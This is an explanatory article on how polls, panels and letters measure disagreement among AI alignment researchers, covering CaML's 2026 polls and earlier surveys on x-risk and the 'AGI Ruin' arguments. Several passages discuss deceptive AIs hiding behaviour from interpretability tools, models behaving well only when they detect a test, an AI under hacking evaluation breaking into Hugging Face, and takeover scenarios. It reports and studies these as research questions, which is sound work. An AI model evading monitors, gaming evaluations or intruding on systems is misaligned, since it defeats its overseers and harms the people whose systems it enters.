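# Polling researchers on contested questions in AI alignment: how disagreement is measured and what the results suggest

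## What does a poll of alignment researchers measure?

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and values that their designers, or humanity at large, intend. Alignment researchers disagree about much of this work, and since 2021 some of them, along with a few small organisations, have polled their colleagues to find out where they disagree. The organisers write a statement or a question, respondents mark how far they agree or give a number, and the organisers publish the spread of answers. The spread is hard to interpret because the same split can arise for different reasons.

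Many of the statements concern two kinds of danger. X-risk, short for existential risk, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, for instance if AI systems permanently took control. S-risk is the risk of astronomical suffering among humans, animals or digital minds (software that can feel, if that is possible). Humanity could survive and such suffering could still occur, while a future with no one in it would contain no suffering, so two researchers who both fear advanced AI may want to work on different problems.

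Much alignment research concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers argue about them from theory, experiments on current models and analogy, and the evidence is consistent with more than one answer. In June 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), an organisation that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, put seven disputed statements to a vote in *Community polls on alignment controversies*. One statement was that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Experiments on current models are relevant to this claim, but researchers disagree about whether the results carry over to far more capable systems. Another statement was that research into the suffering of digital minds is tractable enough to work on, which is partly a judgement about how to use limited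 time.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies the points on which opinions about x-risk differ. About 37% concern causal models (accounts of how one thing would lead to another), 25% forecasts, 19% facts, 16% values and 3% definitions. Experiments most directly settle questions of fact, which make up less than a fifth of these points. Opinions are correspondingly varied, even among people who move in the same circles. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of x-risk work, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 published answers ranged from 5% to 95%, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*.

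### Polls, panels, forecasts and letters

A community poll is a vote open to anyone who visits a forum or follows a link. Such polls are often held on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to do good using evidence and reasoning. Users have been able to embed voting tools in their posts there since April 2025, according to EA Forum's *Polls*. A community poll takes little effort to run and attracts comments, which are often more informative than the votes. But the organisers do not choose the voters, and they cannot tell how many people saw the question but did not vote.

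The organisers of a panel choose the respondents, usually by invitation and sometimes by name. In July 2026, CaML presented the private answers of 14 named researchers alongside an open vote on the Forum. Readers of a panel's results can look up who answered and judge what each person knows. However, the results also reflect the organisers' preferences in choosing researchers, and in a group of 14 each person accounts for about 7% of the result.

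A survey of a defined population needs a rule, set in advance, for who belongs to it. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) polled researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Anyone with at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years was eligible. The organisers estimated that 6,323 people met this rule, and 327 of them, about 5%, answered. That response rate is low, but because the population was defined, the organisers could calculate it and compare their respondents with the membership of the field's professional association, which is not possible in a poll of visitors to a forum.

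Alignment researchers write for forums and inside companies as well as for conferences, so a count of papers would miss many of them. Rob Bensinger defined the population mainly by employer in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021). He sent his questions directly to the research team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked representatives at five other organisations to pass them to everyone there who researched long-term AI topics. Attendance at a meeting, as at the 2026 summit, is a clear alternative, but it lets whoever chose the guests determine the population.

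Some questions ask researchers for a forecast, either a probability or a date, that can later be checked against what happens. Probabilities are usually graded with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. With scores from many questions, readers can tell who forecasts well, which they can't learn from how many researchers agree.

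A forecast can be scored only if its question is exact enough for a stranger to judge the outcome, and few statements in alignment polls are that exact. One commenter on CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, the page for the July vote, advised clarifying every question until it could go on the forecasting site Metaculus, but conceded that fewer people would then take part. Exact wording is not always enough. The summit's organisers asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so a future judge would have to decide whether machines could do jobs that people were still doing. The question about extinction or permanent disempowerment is even harder to score, because nobody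 would be alive to score it if humanity went extinct.

Unlike all of these, an open letter records only agreement. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose only request was that the US government support international work on the methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. An early copy listed 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August.

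The number of signatures is impressive, but it doesn't show what share of employees agreed with the letter. Nobody knows how many read it and declined to sign, or whether they found it too strong, too weak or none of their business. A signature also doesn't show how strongly someone agrees, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the drafting precisely because it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks.

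The letter's signers evidently held different views. In the comments printed with it, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" that the world must coordinate to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Their answers might have been far apart on a scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree, but the letter counts each of them as one signature.

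John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. That reason has little to do with measurement. An opinion is common knowledge when everyone holds it, everyone knows that the others hold it, and so on. A letter with famous names on it can change what people in a field think their colleagues believe.

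### Own views and views about colleagues

Researchers' views on a question can differ from what they think their colleagues believe. Suppose ten researchers consider the claim that today's alignment methods will keep working on much more capable systems. Five agree and five disagree, but each believes that nine of the ten agree.

A researcher's first-order belief is her own view of the claim, and her second-order belief is what she thinks her colleagues believe about it. An organiser who asks only for first-order beliefs will correctly report an evenly divided field, but won't learn that everyone in it expects nearly everyone to agree. If the organiser also asks each researcher to predict the share who agree, the average prediction will be 90%, which is 40 percentage points too high.

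The error affects how the ten behave. Each of the five who reject the claim thinks she is the only one, and may well keep quiet or pick another topic. The five who accept it see no need to argue for it in print, because each thinks only one colleague disagrees. Since hardly anyone then hears an objection, nothing in the group's daily life corrects the mistake.

Alignment researchers have misjudged one another's views. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, respondents generally rejected the idea that alignment research and work on making AI more capable are mutually exclusive, but wrongly predicted that the community would see the two as incompatible. Surveys that ask respondents both for their own views and for their predictions of their peers' views are called metasurveys.

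### What a split vote can reflect

If a poll comes back evenly divided, the obvious explanation is that the respondents understood the sentence in the same way but disagree about whether it is true.

They may instead have read the sentence differently. The summit question about "permanent human disempowerment" drew several comments on what the phrase covers. One respondent did not count a future in which reflected human preferences keep a major influence, even if humans as they exist today are gone. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said need not be bad. Two people with identical expectations about the coming century could therefore give very different numbers, depending on which futures they think the phrase includes. People who give the same number may also have different futures in mind.

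Respondents can also disagree because they have different impressions of what specialists think. Few have studied every claim on a list of fifteen, and a sensible person who has not studied a claim will often rely on what they believe better-informed colleagues think. If one such respondent believes that specialists accept the claim and another believes that they reject it, the two will vote on opposite sides, though neither has an independent view of it. A reliable count of specialists' opinions might resolve their disagreement without any new argument about the claim.

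A single poll result can reflect differences of belief, different readings of the question, and mistaken ideas about what colleagues think, and the distribution of answers alone doesn't show which of them produced it. Evidence and argument address differences of belief, definitions address different readings, and a published count corrects mistaken ideas about the field. To learn which of these is needed, an organiser has to collect something besides votes, such as written reasons, definitions or predictions about colleagues.

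### Why anyone asks

What a poll measures matters partly because the results can affect how money and working time are spent. CaML polls partly to plan its own research, and the summit's organisers asked which risks and fields should receive more resources and which fewer. A funder who sees opinion split over a field of research may back both camps, which is prudent if the camps exist. A commenter suspected that some attendees had answered the summit question by voting for more of everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget and cut one item to pay for another. If so, part of the apparent disagreement over priorities would come from different assumptions about the budget.

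Polls also help authors judge which premises they can take for granted. Michael and colleagues describe what happens in their own field when researchers misjudge this. A junior researcher may avoid a topic she thinks is important because she expects reviewers to dismiss it. Other authors spend pages defending a position they consider provocative when most readers already hold it, or lose much of their audience by building on a premise they wrongly suppose is settled. Michael and colleagues warn that if this continues, groups of researchers may drift apart around different assumptions. They took the idea of polling their field from the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that a discipline's received wisdom rests on "what most people think most people think".

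Outsiders also want to know what the experts agree on, and the wording of the answer matters. A commenter on the summit survey objected that its organisers had invited people partly for their sympathy with one cluster of ideas, given them memos by central figures in that cluster to read, and then presented the poll as what leaders in AI safety agree on. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before opening the memos, and that the published account conveyed a wide range of views. The wording matters for letters too. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported *Pacing the Frontier* under a headline about a "slowdown plan", a phrase that Sawyer, who signed the letter, might not have chosen.

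Michael and colleagues call their results descriptive and state that the issues "cannot be resolved by majority vote". Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is a well-known argument for still giving majorities some weight. If voters judge independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, a majority of eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time is right about 75% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and a larger group's majority is right even less often.

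Nobody has a track record of judging claims about AI systems that do not exist yet, so we cannot tell whether alignment researchers resemble the better jurors or the worse ones. The independence of their answers is also doubtful. Researchers in a small field read the same posts and talk to the same people, and some of the summit's attendees answered with the meeting's agenda and memos fresh in mind, so the 59 answers amount to fewer than 59 separate judgements.

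## What did the 2026 polls on alignment controversies find?

Jasmine Brazilek, Miles Tidmarsh and Jonah Woodward of CaML ran two rounds of polls in 2026, opening the first on 16 June and the public part of the second on 30 July. One reason CaML gave in June was that the people they talked to often had "wildly different perceptions of the balance of opinions". But both rounds asked voters only for their own beliefs, so the results can't show whether voters had misjudged one another's.

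CaML has a stake in several of the answers, because votes for intervening during pretraining, or for compassion as a trait of AI systems, support work it already does. Hugging Face's *Compassion aligned machine learning* lists it as a non-profit, and CaML's *News* describes its main work as generating documents that reflect concern for all sentient beings and continuing a model's pretraining on them. In March 2026, CaML announced that a model trained this way had scored 0.358 on a benchmark of harm to animals, compared with 0.305 for a similar model that had learned by revising its own answers to fit a written set of principles. CaML also runs CompassionBench, a public ranking of AI models on the welfare of non-humans.

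### The June round

CaML put seven statements to users of the EA Forum in June:

- Robust alignment requires an intervention during pretraining.
- Aligning AI to humans will, in practice, avoid moral catastrophes to animals.
- Aligning AI to humans will, in practice, avoid moral catastrophes to digital minds.
- Research into the suffering of digital minds is tractable enough to work on.
- Partially aligned transformative AIs (AIs powerful enough to remake society) are likely to be stable under reflection.
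- Research undervalues alignment to specific values, relative to control.
- Multipolar worlds, in which many competing powers or AI systems share control, will compete away over 90% of the value that would otherwise survive.

CaML published no vote totals or averages for this round, and its later report covers only July. The June results consist of more than 60 comments, which contain arguments on both sides but don't show how common each position was.

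The statement about animals produced the fullest argument. Max Clarke, writing under CaML's June polls, expected aligned AI to treat animals well, because aligning it requires a precise understanding of good and bad that would clearly extend to animals. Ariel Simnegar pointed out that most people care little about animal welfare and concluded that an AI aligned to people wouldn't care much either. But Simnegar hoped AI would speed up the development of meat grown from cells, which would reduce the number of farmed animals. Tidmarsh thought the physics favoured this, since growing a whole animal with a brain and bones can't be the most efficient way to make meat. Tristan Katz of the research group Rethink Priorities was less hopeful, because contamination is a serious obstacle to growing meat in vats and an animal's immune system already solves that problem. Katz added that most people still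 eat animals even though good vegan food exists, and that a very capable AI might engineer animals to yield more meat while ignoring their suffering.

Much of this depends on what the AI is aligned to. Paolo Bova argued that an AI that follows its users' intentions will help them keep farming animals, and that an AI that follows humanity's combined preferences will inherit a preference for humans over other species. Cameron Holmes thought alignment to present-day humans would probably not be enough, but that alignment to humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, would almost certainly prevent a catastrophe.

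Simnegar expected digital minds to fare worse than animals, since people immediately put the first capable chatbots to work. Bova was slightly more hopeful, because a digital mind, unlike an animal, could describe its situation in words. Katz doubted that anyone could usefully study the matter yet. No reliable test for consciousness in AI exists, and developers train language models to respond as humans do, so a model that appears to suffer gives little evidence of suffering. Brazilek replied that CaML measures whether a model's statements and actions treat AI welfare as an open question, which is observable. Brazilek accepted that current methods give weak evidence at best, but thought weak evidence was importantly different from none.

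CaML called an AI stable under reflection if thinking about its values would not change them much. Tidmarsh gave the example of an AI that shares 70% of human values in 2030 and still has the same values in 3030. Clarke thought this very unlikely for a partially aligned system, because he expected almost every such system either to settle into alignment or to drift away from it. Peter McCluskey was more optimistic. He thought research on corrigibility, the property of an AI that does not resist being corrected, retrained or switched off, already outlines how to build such a system, but he was guessing at how diligently companies would apply it. Bova worried that AIs that keep learning while they work throughout the economy will see many cases in which people give up a principle for profit and may learn from them, a problem that reflection alone would not fix.

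CaML used "specific values" to mean any goal other than deference to humans. Control research aims to keep an AI from doing serious harm even if its goals are bad, for example by monitoring it and limiting its access to other systems. Clarke called control a waste of time. Dawn Drescher of Impartial Priorities considered it less reliable than alignment but safer and easier, a stopgap that could provide a few extra years. Drescher preferred it to an incomplete alignment method that might backfire.

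On multipolar worlds, Bova cited economic models of technology races in which competitors skimp on safety even when they understand the danger. Ozzie Gooen answered that halfway-reasonable competitors could have capable AIs negotiate for them. He thought humanity might well lose 90% of the value by his own standards, but his reason was that people would choose different values from his, whether or not power was divided.

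### How the July round worked

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, funded the second round. In its first stage, according to CaML, 14 researchers privately answered 14 statements on an 11-point scale and could add their reasons. The researchers were:

- Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten
- Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering
- Cameron Berg of Reciprocal Research
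- Michael Dickens, independent
- Dawn Drescher of Impartial Priorities
- Javier Ferrando of Amazon
- Cameron Holmes, independent
- Oscar Horta of Animal Ethics
- Tristan Katz of Rethink Priorities
- David Manheim of ALTER
- Chris Pang of NVIDIA
- Raphael Sarfati of Goodfire, a company that builds tools for looking inside AI models
- Jeff Sebo of New York University
- Max Taylor of Animal Charity Evaluators

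The panellists answered as individuals, not for their employers. CaML mentioned 15 panellists in its announcement on the forum LessWrong and in one version of its EA Forum announcement, but 14 in another version, and did not explain the difference. Dickens, Drescher, Holmes and Katz had all commented on the June polls, and Dickens also commented under the public vote in July, so the panel and the public voters may overlap slightly.

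In the second stage, CaML put the same 14 statements and one more to a public vote on the EA Forum. It advertised the vote on LessWrong, and Alexander shared it with his readers. The 15 statements drew 1,444 votes, an average of about 96 each, and more than 100 comments. Voters were to think about roughly the next two years unless a statement gave another timeframe.

| | Statement, in brief | What CaML added in notes or comments |
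|---|---|---|
| 1 | If animals still exist after AGI, their suffering will not persist | Ending nearly all suffering would count |
| 2 | Benchmarks will become useless because of evaluation awareness | Mainly safety and alignment benchmarks |
| 3 | Current AIs can suffer | – |
| 4 | Aligning AI to values has backfire risks that outweigh the benefits | Specific values, as opposed to properties like corrigibility |
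| 5 | Theories of consciousness will give an actionable understanding of AI consciousness | Good enough to build consensus on policy |
| 6 | At the margin, s-risk work in AI matters more than x-risk work | Where to spend the next dollar |
| 7 | If AIs care more about some kinds of beings, the care will spill over to other kinds | For instance from humans to digital minds |
| 8 | S-risk research is making good progress and is on track | – |
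| 9 | Understanding how language models learn is underrated relative to instilling specific behaviours | – |
| 10 | Most current evidence of misalignment comes from models playing a role | A persona cued by the test, or a misunderstood task, and not stable goals |
| 11 | The AI safety community neglects non-human suffering | Neglect of either animals or digital minds is enough |
| 12 | Model wellbeing and model alignment conflict | Practical trade-offs over the next two years |
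| 13 | Research on AI suffering has higher marginal value than research on AI consciousness | Where to spend the next dollar |
| 14 | Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools | AIs that try to hide features of themselves from people |
| 15 | Compassion should be one of the traits that alignment promotes | Public vote only |

CaML wrote many of these clarifications in response to the panel's feedback and added at least one more after the public vote opened. The panel therefore answered statements with less explanation than the public saw, and some early voters saw less explanation than later ones. Differences between the two groups' answers may partly reflect this, as well as who was in each group.

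CaML reports each group's lean, which is its mean answer from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree), and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far answers typically lie from that mean. It told public voters to set their percentage of agreement to the probability they assigned to the statement being true. If they all did, a lean of 0 corresponds to an average probability of 50%, and each point above or below 0 raises or lowers that probability by ten percentage points. CaML admits that it can't distinguish well-informed respondents who think the chances are even from those who chose the middle because they had no opinion. Others who were unsure may have skipped the question.

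### Work on s-risk

The panel and the public differed most over whether s-risk work is more important than x-risk work at the margin. CaML reports a lean of −1.2 for the public and +1.2 for the panel, which are averages of 38% and 62% when read as probabilities.

The choice of panellists probably explains much of the gap. Replying to the report on the Forum, Howie Lempel counted about five of the 14 who seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, another who focuses on astronomical suffering, and at least one more with an unusually strong interest in that area. He doubted anyone would say that close to half of alignment's core researchers work on such subjects. One of the organisers called this fair, but thought it useful to include people who had considered the subject deeply. The Forum version now has a note next to the list of names saying that most panellists focus on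 s-risk. In the LessWrong copy, CaML mentions only in the closing caveats that the panel as a whole is probably more interested in s-risk than the wider field.

Even this panel was divided, with an SD of 3.2, the highest in the set and about what an even spread of answers over all eleven points would give. The panel was also so small that if two panellists had moved from one end of the scale to the other, its average could have leaned the same way as the public's.

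Some voters favoured x-risk work because survival keeps other options open. One commenter under CaML's July polls reasoned that people can still try to solve s-risks if they avoid extinction, but can't do anything more if they solve s-risks and then go extinct. Another replied that in a future worse than death, nobody may be able to improve things. Charlie Guthmann wasn't sure that the future would be good on balance even if humanity survived, which would weaken the case for putting survival first.

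Respondents were more united about how s-risk research is going. The public's lean on the statement that it is making good progress and is on track was −2.0. Only 3 of 73 voters agreed, none more strongly than +1.5, and the panel also disagreed. CaML's heading for this part of its report says most people see the field as underperforming, but the reasons it quotes are milder. One respondent said progress was hard to judge for "lack of clear feedback loops", and another said it depended on how one defined good progress. Respondents could disagree with the statement because they think the problem is too obscure to make headway on or because they think the researchers are doing poor work.

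The public thought s-risk research was behind but still preferred to spend the next dollar elsewhere. A commenter, XelaP, gave a reason that makes both answers consistent. XelaP doubted that much alignment work reduces s-risk in particular, but would have put such work first if it existed. A voter like that shares s-risk researchers' view of what matters but doubts there is anything useful to fund.

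### Compassion and non-human suffering

The statement that compassion should be among the traits alignment promotes had the most support. CaML reports that 89% of public voters agreed with it, with a lean of +2.4 and an SD of 1.9. CaML interprets this as broad support for the values it wants to instil in AI systems, and acknowledges that the statement bears directly on its core mission.

That reading slightly overstates the result. The statement listed compassion alongside helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility, and voters could agree without giving up any of these. It also didn't specify whom the AI should be compassionate towards. CaML wants compassion for all sentient beings, but a voter who only wanted chatbots to be kind to their users could also agree. The result shows that few of these voters object to compassion as one trait among several, but not that they support CaML's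 version of it or its training method. CaML accepts that it still has to show AI companies how broad compassion can coexist safely with other values.

The few objections concerned what a compassionate AI might do to people. One commenter feared that it could override people's current wishes for their own supposed good, and that a sufficiently capable system might even alter people so that they approved of the change afterwards. The commenter would prefer an AI that cares about what people currently want. A supporter of the statement had a related worry and advised others to "be careful what you wish for".

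Public opinion was most divided on whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, with a standard deviation of 3.1. CaML describes two opposing camps. One voter who agreed with the claim complained that "many key players are explicitly anthropocentrists", meaning people who put humans first. A panellist on the same side argued that non-human animals probably experience most of the world's suffering, but only a tiny minority of AI safety researchers take the risk to them seriously.

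Among those who disagreed, one public voter pointed to the work done to make Claude, Anthropic's AI model, care about non-human suffering. The voter also thought that an AI that looks after human interests would look after animals too, because many humans care about them, and that training it separately to care about animals could turn out badly for people. A panellist who disagreed thought that the subject already gets more attention in AI safety than in society at large and is "unlikely to matter if we don't manage alignment in general".

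CaML suspects that the split comes partly from the word "neglected", because some voters compared the attention the problem gets with its size, and others compared it with what most people think. In the arguments above, people also disagree about whether solving alignment for humans would protect animals, and defining "neglected" wouldn't resolve that. Commenters had argued about much the same question in June.

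### Deceptive AIs and interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. If it works well enough, developers could find a hidden goal even in a model that behaves perfectly. The July statement was that deceptive AIs will be able to defeat interpretability tools, for example by encoding a behaviour redundantly across several pathways or by moving it into representations that the tools don't capture.

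In the public vote, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be *able* to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was close to evenly split, with a lean of +0.4 and an SD of 2.6. CaML's report makes a stronger claim, that respondents believe deceptive AIs *will* evade the tools. One voter asked whether a single success would count, which would have made agreement nearly unavoidable. Tidmarsh replied that full disagreement was meant for people confident that interpretability would more or less completely solve deception detection. People who expected good tools with some gaps might therefore have agreed, so the 84% can't all be counted as pessimists about interpretability.

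Panellists focused on how the AI is trained. One expected trouble only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave the AI a large role in training its successor, and wrote that "with reasonable precautions I don't think mech interp is adversarially difficult". The concern about pressure is probably that a model that learns from being caught may learn to hide better. Another panellist foresaw an arms race, in which each side keeps adapting to the other. One public commenter found the statement fairly obvious for an AI with unlimited ability to deceive, but noted that most recent interpretability work assumes a more limited ability, and still considered that work a fine hedge.

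The results don't show whether specialists trust interpretability more than the public does, because CaML doesn't publish which panellist gave which answer. Sarfati's employer builds interpretability tools and others on the panel have technical jobs, but many panellists work on animals or ethics, so the panel's doubts may or may not be shared by its specialists.

### The other ten statements

CaML's report gives figures in its text for only the five statements above and plots the other ten on a chart. According to the text, the 2.4-point gap between panel and public on s-risk was the largest of the round, and no statement divided the public more than the one on non-human suffering or had a higher rate of agreement than the one on compassion.

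The comments under CaML's July polls are more informative about these statements. Several concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test will get good scores that are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Tim Hua thought developers could build tests from records of real use, so that even a somewhat superhuman AI would be unsure whether a situation was real. KyleM doubted that uncertainty would be enough, because a model that changes its behaviour whenever it sees a 30% chance of being tested would still get a misleading score. Brazilek added that a model that often suspects a test in everyday situations might pose less of a problem, presumably because it would behave well there too. Dickens thought the practical question was whether benchmarks are likely enough to fail that nobody should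 count on them, and he thought they are.

The disagreement over the role-playing statement is about what existing experiments show. A model that lies or resists correction in a test may be pursuing a goal of its own, or it may have guessed that it is supposed to play a villain. Commenters applied this question to a July incident in which AI being tested for its hacking skills broke into the company Hugging Face. One thought it plainly wasn't role-play. Tidmarsh thought the break-in was consistent with role-play, since the AI might have been showing its competence or acting as it believed powerful AIs act, but he found it equally consistent with scheming for reward. He suggested that trustworthy interpretability, or experiments designed to separate the two explanations, could settle the question. He added that the behaviour is a problem either way, but that the two explanations require different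 remedies.

CaML had tested whether care for one kind of being spills over to another. It reported that a model it had trained to be compassionate towards all sentient beings considered the wellbeing of digital minds in 9 of 50 answers, compared with 5 of 50 for the original model. CaML calls this "excellent evidence" that compassion generalises, but a difference of four answers in fifty could easily arise by chance. A separate test with an invented animal, the Pardimulon, gave a much clearer result. The trained model named these creatures as the main sufferers in 19 of 20 answers, and the original model did so in 9. In the July comments, Dickens expected spillovers if an AI's care came from a general concern for sentient welfare, and fewer if training had instilled it more arbitrarily. Tidmarsh expected none if developers had either complete control over an AI's values or no control at all,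 but found them plausible if developers had partial control.

Stanislav Krym argued that wellbeing and alignment don't currently conflict, since Anthropic's Claude models report higher welfare than OpenAI's GPT models and are also better aligned. Dickens questioned the welfare comparison because a user can get a language model to claim bliss or torment by asking it to pretend, so its reports may not reflect its experience, if it has any.

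### After the report

CaML describes the July survey as an initial probe, meant mainly to start discussion, and calls for a more rigorous study of opinion in the field. For future rounds, it suggests tighter wording and a separate form that readers of different forums could answer on equal terms. Tidmarsh's Forum profile lists the July polls and posts on other subjects, but no third round.

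## What have other polls of alignment researchers found?

Other organisers had been polling researchers for several years before CaML's two rounds, and most of them asked about the danger AI poses to humanity. The results from 2020 to 2023 are out of date because respondents were judging much weaker AI systems than today's. These polls are still worth comparing with newer ones because the organisers asked very different kinds of question, and researchers agreed far more on some kinds than on others.

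### How likely a catastrophe is, and what form it would take

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger surveyed people working on long-term AI risk and published the answers in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. He asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity does too little technical AI safety research, and second because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. For the first question, he suggested comparing our future with that of a world that had made a huge effort on safety, such as having ten thousand top researchers work on it for two centuries before AGI.

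About 117 people received the questions and 44 answered. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were roughly ten points higher. Among the answers Bensinger printed with comments, the lowest pair was about 2% on both questions and the highest was 98% and 96%. Some people gave very different numbers for the two questions. One answered 20% and 90%, explaining that technical research is necessary but that avoiding disaster takes a much broader effort. Another pointed out that even if researchers solve the technical problems, the people who build AGI might not follow their advice.

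Bensinger plotted each person's answers, coloured by employer, but gave no averages by organisation. Four people at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre, gave answers at or very near 10% on both questions, while a fifth answered 20% and 40%. Only 27 respondents named an employer, five of them from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger worked, and none from DeepMind. These groups are too small to show whether an organisation's staff share a view of the risk.

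The results surprised Bensinger. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a statement much like his first question a probability above 10%. Of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from those organisations in the 2021 poll, 11 (58%) did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but that the result also cast some doubt on his original prediction.

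Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, left aside how likely a catastrophe is and asked what form it would take. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The respondents were to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability between five scenarios and "other":

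- A single AI hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AIs that developers have accidentally trained to seek influence fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- AI makes a war between humans worse.
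- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". Most respondents had a view about which scenario was likeliest, but the similar medians hide this. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three options. If the respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option, their answers would have averaged about 28 percentage points from the mean. The actual averages were between 9 and 18 points, so the group was roughly one to two thirds of the way from complete agreement to complete polarisation.

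The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6. Most respondents (69%) said they now gave the first scenario a lower probability than when they entered the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned that these respondents may only have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first. The median respondent still gave a total probability of 50% to the first three scenarios, in which misaligned AI takes control or erodes human influence.

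Both surveys went to people who had chosen to work on these risks and so were likely to take them seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a 2012 to 2014 survey of several kinds of AI experts. Those in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. Even that survey may have missed sceptics who didn't respond because they thought the subject was too silly.

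At the end of 2025, a user of the EA Forum polled people on what they mean by "doom". The organiser listed eleven outcomes, from a suffering catastrophe to a world in which everyone is much better off but less equal, and asked voters for the mildest one they would still call doom. Of the 21 who voted, about 80% did not count AI taking control from humanity as doom if it killed few people. Twelve voters then estimated the probability of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, given AGI, and their median was 15%. The median for a takeover without mass loss of life was also 15%, but at most seven people answered the later questions.

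These numbers are too small to describe any community, but the organiser's own answers show how much the definition of doom can matter. The organiser put the chance of mass death at 15% and of a bloodless takeover at 60%, and counted both as doom. That made the organiser's probability of doom 75%, though it would be 15% on the majority's definition. The voters' median view was that a 1% chance of doom is enough to make developing AGI unacceptable. The organiser put the limit at 80%, thinking that life after a bloodless takeover might be quite good for the people living then.

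### The DeepMind team on "AGI Ruin"

In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI published a list of 43 arguments for expecting AGI to kill everyone, under the title "AGI Ruin". Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team then rated each argument from agree to disagree, speaking for themselves and not for the company. Their ratings and comments appear in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), which lists nine arguments as drawing the most agreement:

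- AI will not stop at human ability, or need as much evidence as people do to learn.
- An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over.
- Methods that are good at the problems people want an AI to solve will also be good at problems they don't want it to solve.
- Some alignment problems may first appear in situations that are already dangerous.
- Training a system on an exact objective doesn't make it pursue that objective internally.
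- Developers have no reliable signal of whether an output is aligned.
- Corrigibility goes against the grain of consequentialist reasoning, which judges actions by their results.
- A powerful AI will consider options that people can't foresee.
- Human operators have weaknesses, so they can only contain relatively weak AGIs.

The team disagreed most with four other arguments. Yudkowsky argued that someone must use an aligned AI for a "pivotal act", a large task that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. The team agreed that the dangerous period has to end, but not that a few people must end it with one drastic move. One member thought most of the world would gladly support a ban on very ambitious AGI, and that a capable AI would be better used to explain the risks or improve regulation. The team also rejected the charge that alignment researchers confuse corrigible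 AI with AI that acts independently on humanity's behalf. Most members thought people could make progress without being able to come up with all the arguments on the list themselves, and the team didn't think a world's survival depends on having the sort of plan Yudkowsky had in mind.

Sixteen arguments divided the team. They concerned:

- **Strategy:** whether the world can decide not to build AGI, whether narrow AI is enough to make the world safe, whether a weak AI could perform a pivotal act, and whether the AI that performs one must be capable of killing everyone.
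- **The course of AI development:** whether many problems will stay hidden at safe levels of ability, whether fast gains will break several safety measures at once, whether capabilities will generalise further than alignment, and whether alignment lacks the simple core that general intelligence has.
- **Understanding and checking AI:** whether developers can give a system particular inner properties, whether people can check any output powerful enough to save the world, whether an AI that imitates human text can be powerful without an inner process that does more than imitate, whether AIs think in utterly alien ways, and whether several very intelligent AIs would act as one.
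- **The field:** whether it neglects the lethal problems, whether reading Yudkowsky's list could make someone a core alignment researcher, and whether too few people understand the risks.

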